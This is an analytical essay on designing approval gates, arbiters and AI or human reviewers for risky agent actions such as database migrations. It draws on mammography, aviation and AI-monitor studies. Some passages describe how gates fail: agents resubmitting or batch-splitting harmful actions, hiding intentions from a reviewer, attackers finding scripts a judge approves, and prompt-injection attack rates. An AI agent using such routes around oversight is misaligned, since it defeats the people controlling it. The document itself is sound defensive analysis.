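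Some disputes don't need a person. Jarmak recommends sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it. If the reviewers disagree about whether the script matches paused accounts, a read-only query on a copy of the database can settle it in seconds. A senior engineer's time is better spent on questions that a query can't settle, such as whether the company should delete the records at all.

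### How the arbiter's errors enter the total

Under "unanimous or escalate", the rule with k = 3 and r = 3, every split goes to the arbiter. The 10,000 requests then divide up as follows:

| | All approve | All reject | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 0.8 | 51.2 | 48 |
| Safe (9,900) | 8,488 | 1 | 1,411 |
| Total | 8,489 | 52 | 1,459 |

The arbiter therefore receives 14.6% of all requests, and only 3.3% of those are harmful. If the 10,000 requests arrive over a year, the arbiter receives about 28 a week, of which roughly one is harmful. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than nine hours a week.

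An arbiter who approved everything would be right 97% of the time and would seldom hear a complaint, so arbiters can develop approval fatigue just as a single approver can.

Let a be the share of escalated harmful migrations that the arbiter approves. The gate's miss rate is then:

m³ + 3m(1 − m)a = 0.008 + 0.48a

| Arbiter's miss rate, a | Harmful migrations that get through (of 100) |
|---|---|
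| 0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 10.4 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 100% | 48.8 |

At a = 20%, the arbiter is no better than the other reviewers, and the result is the same as for a 2-of-3 vote without an arbiter. The rate of false blocks is also the same as for that vote if the arbiter wrongly rejects 5% of safe migrations. At a = 40%, the procedure is no safer than a single reviewer. An arbiter who approves everything turns the gate into a 1-of-3 rule, and one who rejects everything turns it into a 3-of-3 rule.

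The arbiter also gets harder cases than the reviewers. If a third of harmful migrations have subtle faults, as in the earlier example of hard cases, only those split the panel. An arbiter of ordinary skill would approve 60% of them, and the gate would miss 21.6% of all harmful migrations, no better than a 2-of-3 vote. An organisation that wants to know a should therefore test its arbiter on cases that have already divided reviewers.

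The 109 migrations that two of the three reviewers rejected make up about 7% of the arbiter's cases but 80% of the harmful ones. Telling the arbiter which migrations these are is the obvious response, but the arbiter would then no longer judge blind.

### What the arbiter should see

Seeing the reviewers' verdicts and reasons helps an arbiter find the disputed point, but the arbiter may also side with the majority without checking. Hiding both prevents this, but the arbiter may then miss the line that made one reviewer object, which is the most useful finding of the first review. The arbiter could see only the reasons, but these often reveal the verdicts too.

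The source of an objection can matter as much as its content. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding in the brain. Of these, 33 said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The tool raised many false alarms, so some of that distrust was probably justified. But an arbiter with the same attitude might dismiss a lone rejection on learning that it came from an AI reviewer.

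The arbiter can judge in two stages to get the benefits of both independent judgment and the reviewers' arguments. They first judge the script without seeing the arguments and seal a provisional verdict. The gate then shows them the arguments on both sides, but not the reviewers' names, the vote tally or which arguments came from AI reviewers, and they give a final verdict. The log records both verdicts, so readers can see whether the arguments changed the arbiter's mind.

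The gate can still use the tally, even though the arbiter doesn't see it. For example, it could require approval from one arbiter after a 2–1 vote to approve the migration, and from two arbiters working separately after a 2–1 vote to reject it. If each arbiter has error rates of 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, this rule lowers the gate's miss rate from 3.2% to 1.4%. It adds 109 reviews and about three false blocks.

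### How well arbitration works for mammograms

Breast screening provides the most evidence on how arbiters resolve disagreements between reviewers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in the Norwegian programme. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports an audit of a service around Coventry that used a third reader. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviews two years of consensus meetings at one UK unit.

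| | Splits | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 | 1.9 |
| Coventry area | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 | 2.3 |
| One UK unit | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 | 4.9 |

As in the running example, the great majority of disagreements were false alarms, but they also included many of the real cases. In 23% of the cancers that screening found in Norway, one of the two radiologists had scored the case as normal. Recalling only the women whom both radiologists flagged would have missed those cancers.

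In the Norwegian study, consensus meetings sent home 27,008 women whose two radiologists had disagreed. Within two years, 340 of them (1.3%) were diagnosed with breast cancer. The rate among women whom both radiologists had cleared was about 0.55%. At that rate, about 147 of the 27,008 would have been diagnosed.

The consensus meetings missed about a third of the cancers among the split cases if all 340 cancers were already visible, and about a fifth if only the excess over 147 was visible. Even a fifth may be too high, because some cancers appeared in the other breast, and a mammogram that worries one radiologist may come from a woman with a higher risk of developing cancer later. But an arbiter with a miss rate of 20% to 33% would add nothing to a 2-of-3 vote in the running example.

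Recalling everyone would not have been an easy remedy, because it would have meant recalling about 79 more women for each of the 340 cancers, and some of those cancers would not yet have been detectable. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two. An approval gate could take a similar middle course by having the migration mark the records as deleted and erase them only after 30 days, so that customers with paused accounts have time to complain.

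Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined the effect of replacing the second of two readers with an AI model. They used the records of 45,602 women at two London centres, followed for more than three years. One arm paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's, and the other paired it with a Google model's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases, of which 8,148 were free of cancer.

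The AI created more work for the arbiters. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements between readers, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 36%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The arbiters also rejected most of the extra cases the AI had flagged. In 371 women, cancer was found only after the original screening, either through symptoms or at the next round. At the original screening, the two human readers had flagged 51 of these women, and the first reader and the AI together had flagged 124. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 21 and 31.

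The arbiters had reasons to doubt the AI. They correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Of the cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed, 84 had a known location, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. The arbiters could see the earlier opinions and the AI's marks, but the model did not explain its marks. This is a good reason to require AI reviewers at an approval gate to point to the line of the script they object to.

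### Escalating when an AI judge is unsure

A single AI reviewer has no one to disagree with, but it can pass on the cases it is unsure about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a method, with a statistical guarantee, for deciding how sure a reviewer must be. In the paper, AI judges compare two AI-written texts and predict which one most people would prefer. A judge decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no answer.

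A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. On one test, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead show the model a few examples of one person's preferences and ask it to predict the answer, then repeat this with examples from other people. They measure confidence as the average probability the model gives the winning answer across these simulated people, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. This cut the average error to about 10 points.

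The system sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred cases that people have already judged. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the permitted rate, α.

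For example, suppose 300 cases lie above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 36 of them, or 12%. With 90% confidence, the true disagreement rate is below about 14.8%. The threshold is acceptable if α is 15%, but not if it is 14%.

The judge is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to agree with people on at least a share 1 − α of the cases it decides, where δ is the risk that the sample was misleading. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the target was 85% agreement with δ = 0.1. The system met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and decided 63% of the cases. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. People also disagreed more among themselves on the cases the system declined.

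A judge could meet this guarantee at an approval gate and still be dangerous. If 1% of migrations are harmful, a judge that confidently approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but misses every harmful migration. An organisation would therefore have to set the threshold using only harmful cases. If the judge wrongly approves none of n planted harmful scripts, then with confidence 1 − δ its miss rate is at most R, where (1 − R)ⁿ = δ. To show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the organisation would have to test the judge on 230 harmful scripts and find no wrong approvals.

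The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the sample. It still held when Jung and colleagues tested it on texts from models outside the sample, but nobody in that test was trying to deceive the judge. An attacker can search for harmful scripts that the judge confidently approves.

### Tiers of AI reviewers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges medical questions using three tiers of AI agents, which play nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether it wants to escalate. Either one agent's request or a joint decision by the tier triggers an escalation, but the next tier can refuse the case and send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and decides.

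With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, and the best alternative scored 57.1%. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for multi-agent debate, but the reported uncertainty was nearly as large as that difference. Agents within a tier can talk to each other, so the results don't show how blind reviewers would do.

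The more useful finding for an approval gate is that placing the strongest models in the lowest tier was nearly as safe as using them in every tier, while placing them at the top was less safe. This makes sense because an arbiter sees only what the first reviewers send up. If each of three reviewers missed 40% of harmful migrations instead of 20%, all three would approve 6.4% of them, and even a perfect arbiter could not stop those.

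The system's requests for human help often came from highly confident agents, which usually asked because they considered the case high-risk. A rule that escalated only on low confidence would not have sent those cases to a person, which is a reason to keep a separate trigger for risk.

Letting an arbiter refuse an escalation would be risky at an approval gate. The lower tier might take a refusal as a hint to approve, and the action could go back and forth without anyone taking responsibility for it. An arbiter who returns a migration should have to say what is missing, and the gate should keep the migration on hold in the meantime.

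### How escalation can fail

When reviewers agree on a wrong answer, the case never reaches the arbiter. In the Norwegian study, 735 of the 911 cancers diagnosed between screenings were in women whom both radiologists had cleared. Most of these tumours were probably not visible at the time. Earlier reviews cited by Martiniussen and colleagues found that someone who knew about such cancers could see 20–25% of them on the previous mammogram. At an approval gate, shared errors make the problem worse. Sending the arbiter a random 1% of unanimous approvals would help little, since the 85 migrations in that sample would include a harmful one less than 1% of the time. Planted cases are a far more efficient check.

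A timeout that approves by default can let many more harmful actions through. Suppose the arbiter misses 5% of harmful migrations, but 10% of escalated migrations time out and run anyway. The gate's miss rate then rises from 3.2% to 7.8%. Timeouts are also most likely when the arbiter is busiest, so a requester could learn to submit doubtful actions at those times. A fail-closed gate avoids this by blocking any action that times out. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would show that the arbiter needs help before deadlines start to pass.

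Like repeated repairs, resubmission gives a harmful action more chances to pass. If each attempt goes to a fresh panel and a fresh arbiter who misses 5% of harmful actions, a harmful migration has a 15% chance of getting through within five attempts and a 28% chance within ten. An AI agent can make ten attempts in minutes without any bad intent, just by trying to finish its task. Comparing hashes won't stop this, since adding a space to the script changes the hash. The gate needs to detect requests with the same target and much the same effect, and send them to the arbiter who rejected the first one, with the history attached. It should also assess the combined effect of smaller requests, because an agent could delete the same records in a hundred batches that each look harmless.

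Reviewers may also agree just to avoid an escalation, which delays a colleague's work and invites scrutiny of their own work. Suppose each reviewer who finds a migration suspicious approves it anyway a quarter of the time. The share of harmful migrations that all three approve rises from 0.8% to 6.4%, though a manager might welcome the change because the arbiter's queue shrinks from 1,459 to 1,144.

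Mammogram readers show signs of deferring to experienced colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that two readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced, although it found no harm to the service's results. Hiding reviewers' verdicts from each other reduces deference to a particular colleague, but not the wish to avoid trouble. An organisation should therefore never reward reviewers for rarely disagreeing, and should tell them when a lone objection turned out to be right.

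Some actions can't wait for an arbiter. If customer records are leaking from a public server, an engineer may have to delete them at once. Without an official override, people will work around the review, for example by sharing an administrator password. One model for an override is the "break-glass" access used in hospitals, which lets a clinician open a restricted patient record in an emergency and logs that they did so.

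An override at an approval gate should cover one exact action and expire within minutes. A named person other than the requester should authorise it and give a reason, and the agent should have no way to invoke it. The gate should alert the reviewers immediately, and someone who wasn't involved should examine the case the next day. Where possible, the override should allow only the most reversible action that ends the emergency. For example, if a server is leaking records, taking it offline stops the leak as surely as deleting the records, and the company can switch the server back on later.

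## One approver or several: cost, delay and responsibility

An emergency override lets one named person approve an action alone, because waiting for more verdicts would do more harm than a mistaken approval. The same trade-off applies on a smaller scale to ordinary requests, where a second reviewer adds time and expense to every request but changes the outcome of only a few. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken approval would do and whether the second reviewer would catch it.

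### The case for one approver

With a single approver, the company pays for one review per request, and the action can proceed as soon as that person approves it. Responsibility is also clear. The approver knows that no colleague will catch a mistake, and after a bad migration the company knows whose decision to examine.

In most coding tools, the approver is the user who gave the agent its task. That user has an advantage over an automated reviewer because they know what the instruction meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that Claude Code's automatic check had let through, it found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, and could quickly confirm this if asked. But the user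 also wants the job finished, so the blind procedure excludes requesters.

All of this assumes that the approver reads the request.

### What one approver catches

Anthropic tested that assumption in a trial it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automatic check on the same commands.

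The testers refused 143 of the commands and the check blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
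| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than a tester alone would have stopped, but only 0.6 points more than the check alone.

The testers were also least useful on the 116 commands that the check allowed, where their help was most needed. They refused six of these, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16.

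Approval fatigue probably explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

The trial is strong evidence only about routine prompts. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, and the dangerous command came among many harmless ones. An engineer whose only request that week was to delete production data would probably read it more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that won. The trial counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier test rules that out, because the check seldom blocked safe actions.

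Its data on ordinary use support the same conclusion, with similar limits. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but people evidently do read infrequent requests that describe a whole piece of work. A single approval request for the migration, with its row counts and backup, is closer to a plan than to a permission prompt.

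Tired approvers also stop reviewing actions altogether. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. An organisation that relies on staff to approve each action may therefore find that its staff have not been asked for approval in months.

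Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on the check. The migration is such a change, and Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations on a production database.

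### A single automated reviewer

OpenAI reached a similar design for Codex, its coding agent, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the network. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two agents apart because Codex is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle.

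In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore received three prompts instead of 720, few enough to read properly.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions tried to make the agent run hostile code, leak secrets or upload files, but its denial rate for planted instructions fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers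 often agreed. For a migration that deletes customer records, 90% is still a better estimate than 99% of how often the reviewer would deny a harmful action.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead it, and it sees only the actions that leave the sandbox, so an agent that hides its intentions could send it a harmless-looking request. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its own and OpenAI's products with 72 scenarios, ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's check. These results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because the Claude models gave in to only 0.09% of attacks on average without a check.

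### Why two people can each do less

Adding a second approver to compensate for an unreliable one may make both less careful, because people sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. A related idea is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less answerable because others are answerable too. Schrock, whose draft standard lets a policy require any number of signatures, warns that extra signers can do harm by creating a group "in which no member feels decisive".

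The psychologist Dietlind Cymek measured the effect in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

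In the running example, a 25% drop would cut the share of harmful migrations that each reviewer catches from 80% to 60%. Two such reviewers would both approve 16% (0.40 × 0.40) of the harmful migrations, compared with 20% for one conscientious reviewer. The company would pay for twice as many reviews to stop four more of every 100 harmful migrations, instead of the 16 more that two conscientious reviewers would be expected to stop.

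Pairs did no better than individuals in an aviation experiment either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone as they monitored a system with automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the aid didn't flag, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias, the habit of relying on such an aid instead of looking for oneself, reduced the second kind of error but not the first. At an approval gate, the equivalent of the first error is overlooking a faulty condition that the automated summary doesn't mention.

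### Does blind review prevent loafing?

There is some experimental evidence that hiding the verdicts reduces loafing, even though every reviewer still knows that a colleague is checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

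When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, both searched for as long, and over as much of each image, as people working alone, even though they had been told that only the team's result would count. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals. Two unrelated individuals would have found about 64% between them.

In the visible version, second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted to look like the work of an excellent colleague. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms (0.4 per person compared with 3.8). In the last quarter of the session, the marks disappeared, as though the colleague had grown tired, and everyone had nine unmarked targets to find. Visible pairs found 67% of them, and blind pairs in the other experiment found 70%.

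So blinding changed how people worked but hardly changed what the pair caught. This is the best evidence against the claim that visible review is always worse, but it is limited. Each group had only about 20 people, the scripted colleague never marked anything wrongly, and a difference of three points over nine targets could hide a real effect in either direction. A second inspector who sees no mark on an image also knows less than a reviewer who sees an explicit approval.

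Other studies that Cymek summarises suggest when seeing a colleague's review does reduce a second reviewer's effort. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had other tasks to do, second checkers who could see a reliable colleague's ratings cut their checking substantially, while those who worked blind did not. In a document-checking experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. The danger seems greatest when the reviewer is busy and the colleague is reliable, as is often the case in engineering teams.

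None of this fully explains the 2018 result, because the blind checkers in the chemical plant also had competing tasks and didn't loaf. One difference is that the 2018 pairs monitored the system at the same time, while the later pairs worked one after the other. A blind gate that notifies everyone at once resembles the 2018 arrangement in that respect, so it may still need a remedy for loafing.

### What keeps reviewers attentive

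Individual feedback has the best support. In the 2018 experiment, each member of a second set of pairs expected feedback on their own performance. Each checked about as much as a person working alone, and together they caught more than one person did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports the same pattern, though in that study expecting feedback reduced the loss of effort without clearly removing it.

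Telling reviewers that they are accountable may not be enough to make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. A gate should therefore show reviewers their own results, such as which planted scripts they approved, instead of reminding them of their duties. Sealed verdicts make this easy because each one comes from a named reviewer who couldn't have copied it.

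Planted cases may help in a second way, by making what reviewers are looking for less rare. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare, as researchers have found in mammography and baggage screening. Airport X-ray machines therefore insert pictures of fake weapons into scans of real bags. At an approval gate where 1% of requests are harmful, adding 100 harmless imitations to every 10,000 requests would double the number of cases reviewers have to find. The evidence from mammography and baggage screening involves images, and may not fully apply to reading scripts.

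The evidence for load limits is Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5%, which supports having a limit but doesn't show where to set it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. They would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. Above the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch at normal speed with what they catch when given plenty of time. A large gap would mean that reviewers have the skill but not enough time. The report doesn't test these recommendations.

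Schrock would reserve multiple approvals for rare, high-consequence actions and monitor refusal rates as well as signing times. The software that runs the gate produces the signing times, so an auditor should trust them no more than any other record the gate's operator could edit.

### When a second reviewer pays for itself

In the running example, one reviewer approves 20 of the 100 harmful migrations among 10,000 requests. A gate that also requires a second blind approval lets through 4 if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and 12 if ρ, the correlation between them, is 0.5. Suppose each review costs $20 and each false block costs $200. These prices are illustrative, like the error rates. The second reviewer is worth having if the harm from one bad migration exceeds:

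(cost of the second reviews + cost of the extra false blocks) ÷ misses prevented

| | Unrelated mistakes | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 second reviews | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra false blocks | 470, costing $94,000 | 235, costing $47,000 |
| Misses prevented | 16 | 8 |
| Break-even harm | about $18,400 | about $30,900 |

Shared errors halve both the misses prevented and the extra false blocks, so the break-even point rises by about two-thirds. If the reviewers shared only their misses, it would double to about $36,800.

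By the same method, the first reviewer is worth paying for if a harmful migration costs more than about $3,700. A second reviewer costs the same but has only 20 harmful migrations left to find, compared with 100 for the first.

An inattentive second reviewer is much worse value for money. One who catches 13.6% of what a colleague missed, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, would prevent fewer than three misses. Even if that reviewer never blocked a safe migration, paying $20 per review would be worthwhile only if each miss cost more than about $73,500.

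The share of harmful requests matters more than any of this. If one request in ten were harmful instead of one in a hundred, a second reviewer would be worth the cost when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $1,800. If only one in a thousand were harmful, that threshold would be about $184,000. It is therefore usually better to send only the riskiest requests to a second reviewer.

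An automated check changes the calculation again. Suppose one costs 10 cents a request, misses 17% of harmful migrations and blocks 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its own check on other actions. Human reviewers then see only what it approves. If all the mistakes are unrelated, each layer adds the following:

| Layer added | Harmful migrations it stops (of 100) | Worth adding if one causes harm above |
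|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 83 | $110 |
| One human | 13.6 | $21,800 |
| A second, blind human | 2.7 | $107,000 |

At ρ = 0.5 between the two humans, the last figure rises to about $180,000. The table probably makes the check look better than it is. Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%, and an attacker can look for scripts that the check allows. At 30%, the first human would be worth adding above about $12,400.

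Averages also don't account for whether a company could survive a loss. A business that would close if it lost its customer records shouldn't treat that loss as just another large expense, and could reasonably pay for a second reviewer even well below the break-even point.

### Waiting and availability

The calculation so far includes reviewers' time but not the time that everyone else spends waiting. Blind review shortens that wait because the reviewers can all start at once, whereas showing each verdict to the next reviewer means they must work in turn. Suppose each reviewer takes half an hour on average to answer, with times that vary widely, as waiting times often do (formally, they follow an exponential distribution). Blind review then takes 45 minutes on average with two reviewers and 55 with three, since it ends when the slowest one answers. Working in turn takes an hour on average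 with two reviewers and an hour and a half with three.

Those extra 15 minutes apply to every request, safe or not. If an hour's delay costs $200, the wait adds $50 per request, or $500,000 over the 10,000 requests, and raises the break-even point for a second reviewer from $18,400 to about $49,600. If the agent can do other work in the meantime and nobody needs the migration today, the wait may cost nothing. The delay matters most for urgent requests, which is also when people press reviewers hardest.

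Finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. If $20 buys ten minutes, 10,000 second reviews take 1,667 hours, about one full-time job, and the reviewers must understand the database. They will also sometimes be away on holiday. If two named reviewers each independently answer before the deadline 90% of the time, both answer only 81% of the time, and a fail-closed gate blocks the other 19% of requests.

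A rota solves most of this. With four eligible people, at least two are available 99.6% of the time. But the system has to assign two of those available and accept their verdicts, whatever they are. If all four review the migration and any two approvals are enough (a 2-of-4 gate), 18% of harmful migrations get through instead of 4%. A company could make this change for convenience without noticing that it has lost nearly all the benefit of the second reviewer.

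### The two-person check in the EU AI Act

One rule in European law, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, resembles a blind panel. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches a passer-by's face to a database. As reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance company, the rule bars whoever uses the system from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the fields where police and officials would most want to use such systems.

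So the rule doesn't apply to an agent deleting customer records, or to most other agent actions. It is interesting mainly for the word "separately". Two people who look at the match together and sign one form have presumably not verified it separately. But the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion.

The recital that explains the rule, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, doesn't say so either. It justifies the check by the serious consequences of a wrong match, and allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden. Article 12(3) requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the match, but this would not show whether they did so independently.

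The more natural reading is therefore that each person must do their own comparison but need not do it blind. The FBI's verifier in the Mayfield case may have met that standard, since he examined the prints himself, though he knew his colleague's conclusion. Both people also start from the system's proposed match, so blinding would hide only their verdicts from each other. Sealing the two verifications is still probably the best way for an organisation to show that they were separate.

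The check is not yet binding. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include these, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Those standards may still define "separately".

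### Which arrangement suits which action

An automated check alone suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as a coding agent's network calls or edits to test files. People asked to approve these actions will soon click without reading, so little is lost by not asking them. The check needs testing with planted cases, including hostile ones, and a way to stop and refer the decision to a person after repeated denials. Anthropic's check does this after three denials in a row.

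One human approver, following an automated check, suits actions that are rare enough for a person to review and serious enough to be worth their time, but that the company could recover from. One approver is also the right choice when the main doubt is what the user wanted, because a panel that doesn't know the user can only guess, or when waiting for a second approval would itself do damage. A second approval also adds very little if only one person in the company understands the system.

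Visible review makes sense when the later approver has a different job from the earlier one, or when the rule is aimed at fraud rather than honest mistakes. Cymek suggests using it to train new inspectors, who can learn from a colleague's marks and see that even good colleagues miss things. If false blocks are the greater worry, the restraint her second inspectors showed may be an advantage.

A blind panel depends on more conditions than the other options. The harm the action could do has to be large compared with the money and time the reviews take. Several people or models have to be able to judge the action, and their knowledge has to differ enough that they don't all miss the same faults. They also have to get few enough requests that they read each one, and someone has to measure whether they do.

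For the migration, the review needed probably depends on the backup. If the company has a tested backup that would cost $5,000 to restore, an automated check may be enough on these numbers, though a cautious company would follow Anthropic's advice and have an engineer read the script as well. If there is no backup and a failure would permanently erase the records of thousands of paying customers, the loss could easily exceed $107,000, and a second blind reviewer is worth the wait. Making a backup first may be cheaper than either.
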